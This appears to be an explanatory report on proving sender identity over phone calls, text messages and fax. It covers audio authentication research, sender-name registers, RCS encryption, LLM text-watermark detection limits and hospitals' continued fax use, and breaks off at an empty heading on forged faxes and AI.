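A telephone network that drops a call's digital signature still carries its audio, so two phones can exchange proof of identity through the sound without any changes by the telephone companies in between. A hidden signal, similar to an AI watermark, could identify the caller to the recipient's phone.

### Tones and data connections

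In *AuthLoop*, Reaves, Blue and Traynor (2016) built a modem that sent a cryptographic exchange down the line as sound, because sound is the only channel certain to exist on every phone system. They adapted TLS, the protocol a web browser uses to check that a site is genuine, and cut the exchange from about 97 seconds to about 9. Only one side, such as a bank's call centre, proved its identity, and it needed a certificate.

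Reaves, Blue and colleagues (2017), in *AuthentiCall*, moved authentication to the phone's data connection and left only the conversation on the telephone network. Both phones prove their identities before anyone answers, which adds 1 to 1.41 seconds. Each user must first enrol with a central server and show that they control their number. Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, report that this one-time step takes 22 to 25 seconds.

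AuthentiCall also checks that nobody replaces part of the conversation, by having the phones exchange short digests of the speech during the call. Normal transmission changes 10 to 20 per cent of a digest's bits, while substituted speech changes about 48 per cent. Reaves and colleagues detected 99 per cent of tampered audio and estimated that a typical user would see a false alarm once in six years. But AuthentiCall doesn't work on a phone without a data connection.

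AuthLoop's tones may not survive a modern mobile network. Huang, Li and colleagues played similar tones over China's three main carriers in *Design, Realization, and Evaluation of Faster End-to-End Data Transmission over Voice Channels*, and the sound faded after one or two seconds, while recorded speech did not. The likely cause is software that saves capacity by transmitting only when it detects a voice. The researchers' modem sends rising and falling tones in short bursts, with half-second gaps that reset the voice detector, and it averaged 1,291 bits per second. But these tones fill most of the telephone band, so the people on the call would have to wait for the transfer to finish before they could talk.

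### How CallShield hides the exchange in speech

*CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) hides the data in the speech itself. The caller's phone cuts outgoing speech into 40-millisecond frames. A neural network adds to each frame a faint sound that stands for 0 or 1, and a second network on the other phone reads it. At one bit per frame, the method sends 25 bits per second.

At the default strength, the receiving phone reads 92 per cent of bits correctly on clean speech, but a single wrong bit is enough to make cryptography fail. CallShield therefore expands every 128 bits of data into 511, which lets the receiver repair up to 55 errors. An 8 per cent error rate would produce about 41. CallShield also puts a 15-bit pattern before each message to mark where it starts. If a message still can't be read, the phone sends it again, up to three attempts.

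The two phones must already share a secret key. If the daughter called her mother, they would exchange four messages:

1. The daughter's phone sends a short signal to start.
2. The mother's phone sends a 128-bit challenge, half of it a fresh random number.
3. The daughter's phone combines the challenge with the secret key, using a standard function called HMAC, and returns 128 bits of the result.
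4. The mother's phone does the same calculation. If the answers match, it accepts the caller and sends a signal to finish.

A scammer who recorded an earlier call could not reuse the answer, because the next challenge would be different. A perfect clone of the daughter's voice would not help him either.

On clean audio, 86 per cent of exchanges succeeded at the first attempt. When the phones could retry with a stronger signal, the rate rose to 99.2 per cent, and it stayed above 95 per cent under common distortions. CallShield never accepted an attacker who lacked the key. Rabhi and colleagues report that an exchange takes 63 seconds on average, with up to three attempts. One that succeeds at the first attempt takes 54.8 seconds, including about 46 seconds to transmit 1,144 bits.

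These results come from recorded telephone conversations and a simulated line. The researchers added noise, echo, filtering and delay, but no mobile speech codec such as AMR, which could erase the hidden bits. Many first-attempt failures occurred during silence or other sparse sound. This could be a serious problem in a real scam call, because the challenge is hidden in the mother's voice and takes 21 seconds to send. A frightened person who is mostly listening may not speak enough to carry it.

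### What 25 bits per second allows

A digital signature would remove the need for a shared key. But a 64-byte STIR/SHAKEN signature contains 512 bits and would take

512 ÷ 25 ≈ 20.5 seconds

before any error correction. A whole STIR/SHAKEN token takes minutes. The table assumes that longer messages would use the same error correction as CallShield's challenge, which makes them about four times as long. Huang and colleagues' rate already allows for error correction.

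| Proof | Bits | At 25 bits per second | With CallShield's error correction | At Huang and colleagues' 1,291 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CallShield's answer | 128 | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 64-byte signature | 512 | 20 seconds | 82 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 400-byte token | 3,200 | 2 min 8 s | 8 min 31 s | 2.5 seconds |
| 600-byte token | 4,800 | 3 min 12 s | 13 minutes | 3.7 seconds |

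A designer can choose an inaudible exchange between people who already share a key, or an audible one that also works between strangers. An inaudible exchange between strangers would take longer than most scam victims or clinics would wait.

### Tying speech to a moving mouth

CallShield proves that a phone with the right key is on the line, no matter who is talking into it. Ultrasound Watermark, a system by Hao and colleagues, instead checks that a living person is producing the voice. The caller's phone plays six tones between 20,000 and 21,500 hertz, which are too high for most people to hear, and its microphone picks up the echoes from the caller's moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. A neural network combines the echoes with the speech and adds a faint watermark to the audible sound, which is all that crosses the network. The other phone accepts the watermark if it indicates that the speech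 and movement belong together.

The researchers recorded 22 people reading typical scam sentences into four iPhones and four Android phones. They tried to pass off cloned and replayed speech as live. With no ultrasound, the detector accepted 1 per cent of the fakes, and with unrelated mouth movements it accepted none. But when the researchers paired the fake speech with another person's movements for the same sentence, the detector accepted 30 per cent of the clones and 37 per cent of the replays. A scammer who mouthed the words along with a clone might therefore fool the detector fairly often.

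A scammer could also speak naturally while software changed his voice, so that his mouth moved with the words. Hao and colleagues argue that the conversion would delay the audio too much for it to match his mouth movements. The three programs they timed took between 36 and 179 milliseconds. This defence is fragile because software gets faster, and a scammer who altered the app might delay the ultrasound recording by the same amount.

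The results also depend heavily on the codec.

| Codec | Kilobits per second | Genuine watermarks detected | Clips wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 19% |
| G.711 | 64 | 98% | 19% |
| Opus | 96 | 97% | 20% |
| G.722 | 64 | 45% | 6% |
| Opus | 48 | 8% | 50% |
| Opus | 16 | 7% | 45% |
| Speex | 16 | 6% | 1% |

The G.711 codec did not worsen detection, which is encouraging for landlines. However, at this setting the detector wrongly accepted about one clip in five even without a codec, and a real line also filters the sound. In a separate test, removing all sound outside 300 to 8,000 hertz cut detection from 93 to 29 per cent. The telephone band is even narrower, and the live trials did not test it because they ran over internet calls.

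Even a perfect version would stop only some scams, because the detector is not tuned to a particular speaker. A scammer who ran the app and used his own voice would pass.

### Callbacks, bank apps and family passwords

The simplest check, which the UK regulator Ofcom recommends, is to hang up and call back on a number one already knows. The new call goes to whoever holds that number, so spoofing the number or cloning the voice doesn't help the scammer. The scammer would have to divert the call, for example by taking over the mobile account of the person being impersonated. The check works on any phone and needs no preparation beyond having the number. Its main weakness is that a caller who describes an emergency gives the victim a strong reason to stay on the line.

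Wang and colleagues automated the callback. When a call arrives, the recipient's phone holds it and calls the displayed number to deliver a random four-digit code. A genuine caller's phone receives the code and sends it back on the original call as keypad tones. If the number is spoofed, the code goes to the number's real owner, and the scammer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The recipient's phone then rings and shows whether the check succeeded. The two phones need no shared key or certificate, so the method works between strangers who both have the software.

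The fastest version, between internet phones, took 4.7 seconds. It puts the code in the caller-ID field of a missed call, so the defence itself uses spoofing. A telephone company that blocks invalid numbers might also block the code, but a version that used only keypad tones took just a second longer. The check took about 13 seconds between landlines with an add-on box, about 20 between mobiles, and 29 for the slowest combination. Like a correct A-level attestation, a successful check confirms only the number.

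Some banks' apps show whether the bank is currently on the phone to the customer. The bank has already identified the customer, and the app has a data connection, so the proof doesn't have to be sent through the call's audio. But the customer has to open the app during the call, and a scammer may invent a reason not to trust the app.

A family password is a shared key that takes two seconds to say. It works on a landline and costs nothing. If the mother and daughter pick a word at random from a list of 2,000, a scammer has a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting it in one guess, but many families would choose something easier to guess, such as their dog's name. Unlike CallShield's answers, the word is the same every time, so a scammer who tricks the daughter into saying it can use it on her mother. Either of them may also forget it under stress.

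Calls inside encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and FaceTime avoid the telephone network. The scammer can't just type in the daughter's number, because the app connects accounts that users set up beforehand. He can still steal her account, or open a new one with her photograph and say that she has changed her number. These apps have the many users that the research systems lack, but they need a good data connection. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, that 3.4 billion people live within reach of mobile data but cannot afford it.

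There seems to be little published evidence on how many people use bank-call checks or family passwords, or how much fraud these prevent. Ignoring calls from unknown numbers is a cruder defence, but it is better documented. Wang and colleagues cite a YouGov finding that nearly 90 per cent of people do this. It blocks some scams, but it also blocks legitimate calls, such as those from a clinic, and it doesn't stop a scam call that displays the name of someone's daughter.

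### Enrolment and missing proof

Apart from the manual callback, all these methods require both sides to prepare. A family can agree on a key or a password, and a bank can set one up when a customer opens an account. But a police officer, a delivery driver or a clinic calling a new patient has no earlier contact to rely on. The audio systems therefore work best in relationships where an app or a password would often be quicker.

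As with STIR/SHAKEN signatures, a lack of proof on a stranger's call is only weak evidence of a scam until almost every honest caller supplies proof. Suppose again that 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, and that no scammer can supply proof. If 5 per cent of honest callers supply it, a call without proof has a 1 in 950 chance of being a scam, barely higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for any call. The chance rises to about 1 in 50 if 95 per cent of honest callers supply proof, and to 1 in 11 if 99 per cent do.

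People who have enrolled with each other can benefit before everyone else enrols. If a daughter's phone always proves its identity, her mother has reason to doubt any call in her name that lacks proof. Wang and colleagues suggest marking such contacts in the address book, so that the phone always runs the check when their number appears, even if the caller does not request it. A scammer would then have to explain the failure, perhaps by saying that the phone is damaged. This excuse would be more believable if genuine calls sometimes failed too, as up to 5 per cent did in CallShield's tests with common distortions.

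An ordinary landline telephone cannot run any of this software. It can take part through Wang and colleagues' add-on box, but somebody has to buy the box and plug it in. The box is a modified commercial call blocker for elderly and vulnerable people, so some of the households that most need the check may already be willing to own one.

Mobile phones present a different obstacle because phone makers restrict access to call audio, which systems that leave the telephone network unchanged need. Huang and colleagues had to connect each phone to a laptop because ordinary apps could not run their modem. On Android, Wang and colleagues' app had to play the keypad tones through the loudspeaker and pick them up through the microphone, which caused much of the 20-second delay. Apple and Google could remove these limits, but opening call audio to every app would make it easier for a malicious one to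 listen in. They could avoid that by building the check into the phone themselves.

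## Text messages: sender names, registers and the replacement of SMS

A text message has no audio in which to hide proof of identity and little room for written proof. Its sender field is also easy to fake because it can show a name instead of a number.

### From the clinic to the phone

Suppose the clinic texts a patient about an appointment. Its booking software sends the message, the patient's number and the sender name "CityClinic" to an *aggregator*, a company that sells bulk texting and connects to many mobile operators. The aggregator passes the text to the patient's operator, either directly or through a second aggregator with a cheaper route. The operator stores the text until it can reach her phone, which then shows "CityClinic" at the top.

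Swoop's *SMS Sender ID register*, a customer guide from an Australian telecoms company, describes a sender ID as an 11-character string shown in place of the mobile number. The clinic chose the string, and nobody signed it. An aggregator with weak checks might accept the same name from a scammer. Phones usually group texts by sender name, so the scammer's message would appear in the same thread as the clinic's genuine ones.

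The patient's phone has almost nothing to check the sender's name against, because the only metadata in an SMS are the sender ID and a timestamp (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025, *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*).

Operators also exchange texts over SS7, which relies on trust between them. Someone who gets access through a careless or dishonest operator can therefore send texts with a false origin, and may be able to divert texts meant for another phone, including login codes from banks. Operators filter SS7 traffic for this kind of abuse, but they can't verify a text's origin as they could if it were signed.

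Some scammers bypass the operators with an *SMS blaster*, a portable fake mobile mast that sends texts directly to nearby phones. According to *Week 36*, a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), these devices exploit a weakness in the outdated 2G standard and can forge the sender. The operator doesn't know the texts exist, so only filters on the phone itself can catch them. GSMA reports cases in countries including Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand.

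### Room for a signature

A single SMS holds 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits. English text normally takes 7 bits per character, which gives the familiar limit:

1,120 ÷ 7 = 160 characters.

A 64-byte signature would take up 46 per cent of a text message and leave room for 86 characters. Chinese and Arabic need 16 bits per character, so a signature would cut those messages from 70 characters to 38.

The phone would also need to know which certificate to use for the check. A full 400-character token like the one for the clinic's call would by itself take up three linked texts, and businesses pay for each text. The industry could design something more compact, but operators, aggregators and phone makers would all have to adopt it for a service that many of them hope to replace.

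### Why a text watermark needs more words

A text watermark needs no separate field, but it does need enough words to form a pattern. In Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the software uses each token to divide the vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list for the next token. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a green token. A detector that can recreate the lists counts the green tokens and calculates

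z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The result shows how far the count exceeds chance, measured in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text would exceed about 3 times in 100,000.

In one of their tests, γ was 0.5 and about 80 per cent of the tokens in marked text were green. At that rate, a 35-token text has 28 green tokens, and

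z = (28 − 17.5) / √(35 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5,

so the detector misses it. A 200-token text has 160 green tokens and a z of about 8.5. The detector needs 45 tokens to reach the threshold, while a full SMS in English has about 40. The table also shows what happens if only 65 per cent of tokens are green.

| Tokens | Rough length | z if 80% are green | z if 65% are green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Half an SMS | 2.7 | 1.3 |
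| 40 | One full SMS | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | Two and a half SMS | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | Five SMS | 8.5 | 4.2 |

The minimum length for detecting a watermark depends on the settings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with a z-score of 7.4, using a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. But detection also requires the model to have some freedom in its choice of words. A sports report full of dates and times scored only 2.4. Appointment reminders, delivery notices, bank alerts and the scams that imitate them have similarly fixed wording.

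A lower threshold would catch more short texts but also cause many more false alarms. Americans exchanged nearly 2.2 trillion SMS and picture messages in 2024, according to CTIA's *2025 Annual Survey Highlights* (2025). That is about 6 billion a day. If none of them had a watermark, a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 180,000 messages a day, and a threshold of 3 about 8 million.

Later methods detect more, though mostly in texts longer than an SMS. In *TTMark*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text. *TIDEmark* (2026) notes that Google uses it in Gemini and that Anthropic has announced it for future Claude models. In texts of 200 tokens, the detector found 71.8 per cent of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and 50.3 per cent at 1 in 100,000. When Chen and colleagues marked pairs of tokens instead of single ones, detection rose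 to 87.5 and 73.2 per cent. They calculate that pairing multiplies z by about 1.4 when the model has little choice of words, the same gain as doubling the length of the text.

Texts as short as an SMS remain difficult to watermark. *DMark* (2025), which concerns models that don't write strictly from left to right, found that texts under 50 tokens need a watermark so strong that it noticeably damages the writing.

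Any phone could check the public-key watermark in *DHMark* (2026), but the watermark works best with 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, the length of 25 to 50 full text messages.

A scam that develops over a long exchange gives a detector more text to analyse. If a chatbot sends ten replies of 20 tokens each and the 80 per cent rate holds, the combined z-score is 8.5. However, somebody would have to read a private conversation, combine the messages and hold the right key.

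### Registers in place of signatures

Several governments have set up registers of sender names as a substitute for digital signatures. A register records which organisation may use which name, and operators and aggregators check incoming texts against it. The text contains no proof of who sent it, so the recipient has to trust that the companies that handled it checked the name.

Singapore began piloting a register of SMS sender names in August 2021. After a surge in SMS scams, the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, brought the launch of a fuller register forward to March 2022 (IMDA, 2022). Joining was voluntary at first, and operators blocked texts that misused a registered name. Since 31 January 2023, every organisation that texts under a name has had to register. Global Compliance News (2022) reports that foreign organisations must first obtain a Singapore entity number.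 The law firm Rahmat Lim gives the fees as S$500 to join and S$200 a year for each name.

In Singapore, texts with unregistered sender names arrive under the heading "Likely-SCAM". The telecoms news site Commsrisk reported a plan to block them entirely after July 2023, but the government's page, Smart Nation's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*, still describes labelling.

IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports that SMS scams fell by 64 per cent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. That is a large fall for a voluntary register with little more than 120 members, and the register was probably not the only cause. The comparison seems to start during the surge, and operators were taking other measures against scam calls and texts. SMS scams fell from 10 per cent of all scam reports in 2021 to about 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2022. These figures don't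 cover the compulsory system, which began later.

Australia's register took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) from ACMA, the country's communications regulator. An organisation usually registers through its telecoms company, which must check that the organisation has a good reason to use the name, such as a matching business name or trademark (ACMA, 2025). Operators must label unregistered names "Unverified", and phones group all texts with that label in one thread, separate from the genuine sender's messages. Telecoms companies risk a penalty of up to A$250,000 for each breach of the rules. The launch announcement mentions no fee for senders.

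Organisations had registered more than 17,000 sender names shortly before the 1 July launch, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the register's effect on scams yet. Australians lost nearly A$18 million to SMS scams in the year before the launch, which provides a baseline for later results. For now the "Unverified" label is ambiguous, since ACMA acknowledges that a text marked this way may come from a scammer or from a legitimate business that has not registered.

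In the United States, businesses register themselves and their texting campaigns, because carriers generally don't let a business show a name in place of a number. A business that uses software to send texts from an ordinary ten-digit number registers through its messaging provider with The Campaign Registry, an industry body, and describes what it plans to send. Carriers may block unregistered traffic or charge more for it. Registration typically costs a few dollars for the business and up to about $10 a month for each campaign, plus charges for vetting. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much fraud this prevents.

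### What registers miss

Most scam texts in the best available data don't show a name as the sender. Agarwal and colleagues studied 1.2 million texts that customers of a large UK mobile operator reported between March and July 2024. They classified 40 per cent of the distinct messages as scams, with the help of an AI model whose labels they checked against a hand-labelled sample. About 92 per cent of the sender IDs behind the scams were ordinary phone numbers and about 7 per cent were names.

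These figures count senders, not messages, and one false bank name can reach thousands of people. They also leave out texts that the operator's filters had blocked. Still, a register of names doesn't stop a scammer who texts from many SIM cards. Singapore exempts texts sent from a SIM card under its own mobile number, and Australia's rules don't cover numeric senders, according to the vendor 1Stream. UK shops sell pay-as-you-go SIM cards without identity checks, and half of the scam numbers in the study were still active after 48 days.

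Scammers also use slightly misspelled company names as sender names. Agarwal and colleagues found "evroi" for the parcel company Evri and "santandar" for the bank Santander. A voluntary register that blocks only exact copies would let these through, whereas a compulsory one would label them as unregistered. But the researchers cite evidence that people judge a text more by its content than by its sender, so some recipients may not notice the label.

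Registers of sender names don't stop texts sent from fake masts, because no operator handles them. Hong Kong has had a register since 2023, but Commsrisk reports that police there stopped a driver hired to circle the city with unexplained electronic equipment. City of London Police's *Man jailed for role in “SMS Blaster” fraud operation* (2026) reports a conviction over a device that bypassed blocks on malicious names and links. GSMA's *FS.67 SMS Blasters Briefing Paper* (2026) advises operators on detecting the devices. Some phones let their owners turn off 2G, which removes the weakness the Swiss bulletin describes.

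The registers also don't cover internet messaging. In the UK study, 943 of the scam sender IDs were email addresses, which suggests that the messages arrived through Apple's iMessage. Most of these messages were parcel scams.

### RCS and its verified senders

Rich Communication Services (RCS) is the mobile industry's intended replacement for SMS. It works in the phone's normal messaging app but sends messages over a data connection, so they can be longer and include high-quality pictures. GSMA publishes the common specification, with contributions from Apple and Google, according to its *iOS 26.5 brings E2EE for RCS*.

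RCS can carry more proof of a sender's identity than SMS. A business creates a profile with its name and logo, and the companies that run the service check the business before it can send messages. The patient would then see a verified clinic instead of an unchecked sender name of up to 11 characters. In effect, the delivery system has a built-in register of senders. More than 7,300 brands applied through the messaging company Infobip in half a year, according to TelcoNews.

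Messages from individuals don't get this check. A scammer with a cheap SIM card can use RCS under his own number. Agarwal and colleagues linked one parcel scam in their data to a group known for fraud over iMessage and RCS.

### Encryption and the scanning of messages

RCS chats between iPhones and Android phones had no end-to-end encryption until 11 May 2026, when Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) announced it for iOS 26.5. Android users need the latest version of Google Messages, according to Google's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today* (Weber, 2026). Encryption is on by default, and a lock icon marks encrypted chats. The lock means that nobody between the two phones can read the messages, but not that the person at the other end is honest or is who he says he is.

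End-to-end encryption in RCS prevents carriers from scanning message content. The digital rights group EFF confirms in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* (Klosowski, 2026) that Google, Apple and the carriers cannot read it. An operator's SMS filter can check every text for known scam links and wording. With encrypted RCS, the companies that run the service can still see suspicious behaviour, such as an account messaging thousands of strangers, but any check of the words has to run on the phone, as would a watermark detector. Recipients can also report a scam, which gives the operator a readable copy.

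It is hard to say how much protection this gives up. About 78 per cent of the distinct scam texts in the UK study contained no link, and all of them had got past filters that could read them. The study cannot show how many other texts the filters stopped, though operators evidently consider the filters worth running. A filter on the phone could provide much of the same protection without giving the operator access to private messages, if phone makers keep it up to date.

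### Why phones still fall back to SMS

RCS is growing quickly from a small base. People were sending more than a billion RCS messages a day by May 2025, according to MacRumors' *More Than 1 Billion RCS Messages Are Sent Daily* (2025). Even if all of them had been sent in the United States, SMS and picture messages there would still have outnumbered them by about six to one. US traffic in those older formats rose by nearly 42 billion messages in 2024. Businesses also still rely on SMS, which made up 62 per cent of Infobip's traffic in 2025, although Infobip's RCS traffic tripled (TelecomTV's *Infobip’s 20-year analysis of 3.8 trillion messages reveals key trends* (2026)).

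A phone falls back to SMS when the other phone, either carrier or the data connection doesn't support RCS. Coverage is uneven even in rich countries. Telstra, Australia's largest operator, launched RCS in 2026, but Optus and Vodafone customers didn't have it (Information Age's *Optus, Vodafone users miss out as Telstra launches RCS* (2026)). Three Japanese carriers supported it between Android phones and iPhones by September (ケータイ Watch's *携帯3社がAndroidとiPhone間の「RCS」対応、暗号化も グーグルが案内* (2026)). Encryption also needs support from both people's carriers, so Daring Fireball's *iOS 26.5 Includes Beta Support for End-to-End Encrypted RCS Messaging* (2026) doubts that all RCS messages will ever be encrypted.

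SMS remains in use because it works on almost any mobile phone, needs no data plan and lets a bank or clinic reach customers without knowing what phones they have. As long as phones accept SMS, scammers can choose it over RCS, and fake 2G masts can deliver it. A phone that rejected SMS would be safer from both, but its owner would miss login codes and reminders from clinics.

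## Fax: what the machine discards and why institutions still use it

Clinics keep fax machines, much as they keep sending SMS, because almost every organisation they deal with can receive a fax. When a clinic refers a patient to a hospital, a doctor might write the letter on a computer, add a colour photograph of a skin lesion and sign the file digitally. A clerk then prints the letter and faxes it.

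### From document to dots

Fax machines usually follow *Standardization of Group 3 facsimile terminals for document transmission* (2003), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The machine divides each 215-millimetre line of the page into 1,728 dots and records each one as black or white. It scans 3.85 lines per millimetre down the page, or 7.7 in an optional finer mode. This gives a resolution of about 204 dots per inch across and 98 or 196 down.

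At the standard setting, a fax machine records an A4 page as just under 2 million dots of one bit each. An ordinary colour scan of the same page, at 300 dots per inch and 24 bits per dot, contains about 209 million bits before compression. The fax therefore contains less than 1 per cent as much data as the scan.

Even 2 million bits would take nearly three and a half minutes to send at 9,600 bits per second, one of the standard's optional higher speeds. The machine reduces the number of bits by coding each line as alternating runs of white and black, a method described in an early draft of the standard published by the IETF. A line with 800 white dots, 12 black ones and 916 more white ones becomes a few short codes. A modem turns these codes into tones and sends them down the telephone line.

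On an IP network, the call can carry the tones as ordinary audio, or a gateway can decode them and send the data in packets. The hospital's machine prints the dots, or a server stores them as an image. *File Format for Internet Fax* (McIntyre, Zilles and colleagues, 1998) defines a version of the TIFF image format for this purpose.

### What the hospital does not receive

When a doctor faxes a digitally signed letter to a hospital, the machine sends only an image of the page, so the signature, the file's metadata and any C2PA record are lost. Faxing straight from a computer has the same result, because the software converts the letter to the same kind of image. The hospital's server could attach a new C2PA record to the image it stores, but this would prove only what the hospital received.

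The fax machine turns the photograph of the lesion into a pattern of black and white dots. Most image watermarks are slight changes in colour or brightness, so this conversion would probably erase them. This is an inference from how the machine works, not a test result.

The standard includes optional modes for colour, shades of grey and file transfer. The last can carry any kind of file, so in principle it could deliver the signed letter intact. But both machines must support it, and a clinic that can rely on this could probably use email or a medical records network instead.

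A watermark in the wording would survive better than one in the image, because the fax preserves the words. A 300-word letter has about 400 tokens, and even if only 65 per cent of them were green, its z-score by Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula would be 6, well above their threshold of 4. To detect the watermark, the hospital would have to convert the image back into text with few errors and run the right detector. A prescription would be much harder to check, for the same reasons as a text message.

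The clinic could also print a digital signature on the page as a QR code. A code with 37 squares on each side can hold a 64-byte signature and a short reference number. If the clinic printed it 4 centimetres wide, each square would be about four scan lines high even at the coarse setting, which should be enough for a scanner to read. The European Union's COVID certificates used signed QR codes that worked on paper. For a prescription, the signature would have to cover the patient, drug, dose and date, or a forger could copy the code onto another page. Pharmacies would also need software to check the signature.

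A hospital's fax machine cannot detect whether a fax was scanned from paper, because the ITU requires computer-generated faxes to produce the same signals on the line as scanned pages. An AI-written letter faxed from a laptop therefore looks like any other fax.

### Who the page appears to come from

The sender's own machine supplies the name, number and time that usually appear at the top of a fax. Epson's *Entering Fax Header Information* tells users to type in a sender name of up to 40 characters and warns that some machines reject faxes without this information. A forger can get past those machines by typing in a clinic's name. US law requires the line, according to a machine manual on ManualsLib (*WARNING FOR THE SETTING OF HEADER AND FOOTER*), so recipients are used to seeing it on legitimate faxes.

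The machines also exchange identification signals before the page is sent. In its standard for this exchange, ITU (2005) makes the sender's identification optional and suggests it may provide additional security. But the signal is unsigned, so the receiving machine can't use it to verify who is sending the fax.

The telephone company can offer better evidence of the sender's number than the number printed on the page. The FCC's definition of "voice service" includes transmissions to a fax machine, so a fax call on an IP network can carry a STIR/SHAKEN signature. The signature covers the call but not the page. A forger who rents a number in his own name can get a correct A-level attestation for the call and still put the clinic's name and number at the top of the page. The hospital could catch him if its equipment records the calling number and someone compares it with the one on the page.

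An ordinary fax page has no field for a digital signature, but the standards have long offered one as an option. ITU (1997) described two security systems for fax, ten years before email's DKIM. One of them uses RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures. Under the ITU's 2005 standard, the sending machine can add a "security page" with the sender's identity and public key, the date and time, and a signature over the fax data. The receiving machine can check that nobody has changed the document since the sender signed it.

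The weakness is in proving who a key belongs to. The security page has a place for a certificate, but the standard leaves its precise definition "for further study". A hospital could register the keys of clinics it already works with, but not those of strangers. Both machines must also support the option.

### Why hospitals still fax

The best figures on fax use in US hospitals count fax and post together. They come from ASTP, the US health department's technology office, and cover how hospitals exchange summaries of a patient's care when the patient moves to another provider. The table gives percentages of hospitals.

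| Method | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often send by mail or fax | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Sometimes send by mail or fax | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Often receive by mail or fax | 47 | 42 | 35 |
| Sometimes receive by mail or fax | 29 | 35 | 40 |
| Often send by Direct, a secure messaging system | 42 | 51 | 58 |
| Often send through national records networks | 20 | 34 | 48 |

Many hospitals now use fax and post occasionally instead of regularly, but few have stopped using them. The share that sent records by fax or post at least sometimes fell only from 71 to 67 per cent in five years, and the share that received them that way barely changed. About 58 per cent of hospitals answered the 2023 survey, so the exact figures may be wrong if those that replied were better equipped than the rest.

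The trend since then is less clear. *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals*, a government summary updated in June 2026, reports that 76 per cent of hospitals can now send, receive, find and integrate records electronically. But Schiavone, in *After Decades of Federally Funded Digitization, Hospitals Still Love to Fax*, finds no net fall between 2018 and 2025 in the share of hospitals that often send records by fax or post. That would mean either that the share rebounded sharply after 2023 or that the survey changed how it counted. Schiavone works for a firm that advises investors and presents online fax companies as an opportunity, so his chart alone is weak evidence.

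Both trends can be real, because a hospital with modern software still has to communicate with partners without it. According to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Data Brief on EHR Adoption* (2026), 93 per cent of US mental health and substance use facilities keep at least some records electronically, but only 19 per cent take part in a health information exchange. A hospital that discharges a patient to a facility outside an exchange may have to print or fax the record, even if both keep their records electronically.

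Small hospitals rely on mail and fax more than larger ones do. *The types of hospitals still most likely to share medical records*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Mail or fax was the most common way for small hospitals to send records, at 47.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for medium and large hospitals.

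HealthLeaders lists other barriers that hospitals report, including software from different vendors that doesn't work together, difficulty matching a record to the right patient, and trouble finding a doctor's Direct address. A fax needs only a telephone number, and a clerk at the other end can work out which patient it concerns. US privacy rules also let doctors fax records to one another if they take reasonable care, so a clinic that has always faxed records has little reason to stop.

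### Attempts to retire it

Governments have tried to restrict or replace fax. In England, the health secretary barred the National Health Service from buying fax machines from January 2019 and told it to stop using them by the end of March 2020. Japan's government tried to end faxing in its ministries in 2021 but backed down after officials raised several hundred objections. German lawyers have had to file court documents electronically since January 2022, but they can still use fax when the system fails.

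Austria has banned faxing sensitive health data since 1 January 2025, according to *Umstellung von Fax auf neue elektronische Kommunikationsmittel im Gesundheitsbereich* (Weber, 2025). The law is intended to ensure that such data travels only through encrypted channels that comply with privacy rules. As with RCS chats, encryption alone does not stop a forger, so the replacement must also verify the sender.

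A new US rule does include such a check, but only for claims attachments, the clinical notes and test results that an insurer may request before paying a bill. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, finished the rule in March 2026. According to CMS's *Administrative Simplification; Adoption of Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments Transactions* (2026), Congress first called for a standard for these documents in 1996. Providers and insurers have until 26 May 2028 to comply with the new rule.

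Under the rule, an electronic signature on an attachment must verify the signer's identity, show that nobody has altered the document since it was signed, and make it hard for the signer to deny having signed. The doctor's letter lost these protections when it was faxed. An insurer still could not tell from such a signature whether the notes were true or whether AI had written them.

CMS announced that the rule "phases out fax machines" and would save taxpayers $781.98 million a year, but the body of the announcement describes that figure as a projected saving for the healthcare industry. The saving comes from less paperwork, and the announcement gives no estimate for fraud.

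The rule also covers less than the headline suggests. CMS says organisations must comply only for transactions they conduct electronically, so a clinic that handles its claims on paper can apparently keep faxing. The agency dropped a plan to cover prior authorisation, the approval that insurers require before some treatments, after commenters warned of conflicts with other rules. Schiavone points out that no mandate requires referrals, discharge summaries or requests for records to be sent digitally.

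US rules require doctors who prescribe controlled drugs electronically to pass a two-factor identity check, and the prescription carries a digital signature. If a pharmacist receives a faxed prescription for one of the most tightly controlled medicines, such as oxycodone, they normally need the signed original before dispensing it, with exceptions for hospices and care homes. For less restricted drugs, including many sedatives, a fax of a signed prescription is enough.

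### Forged faxes and what AI changes

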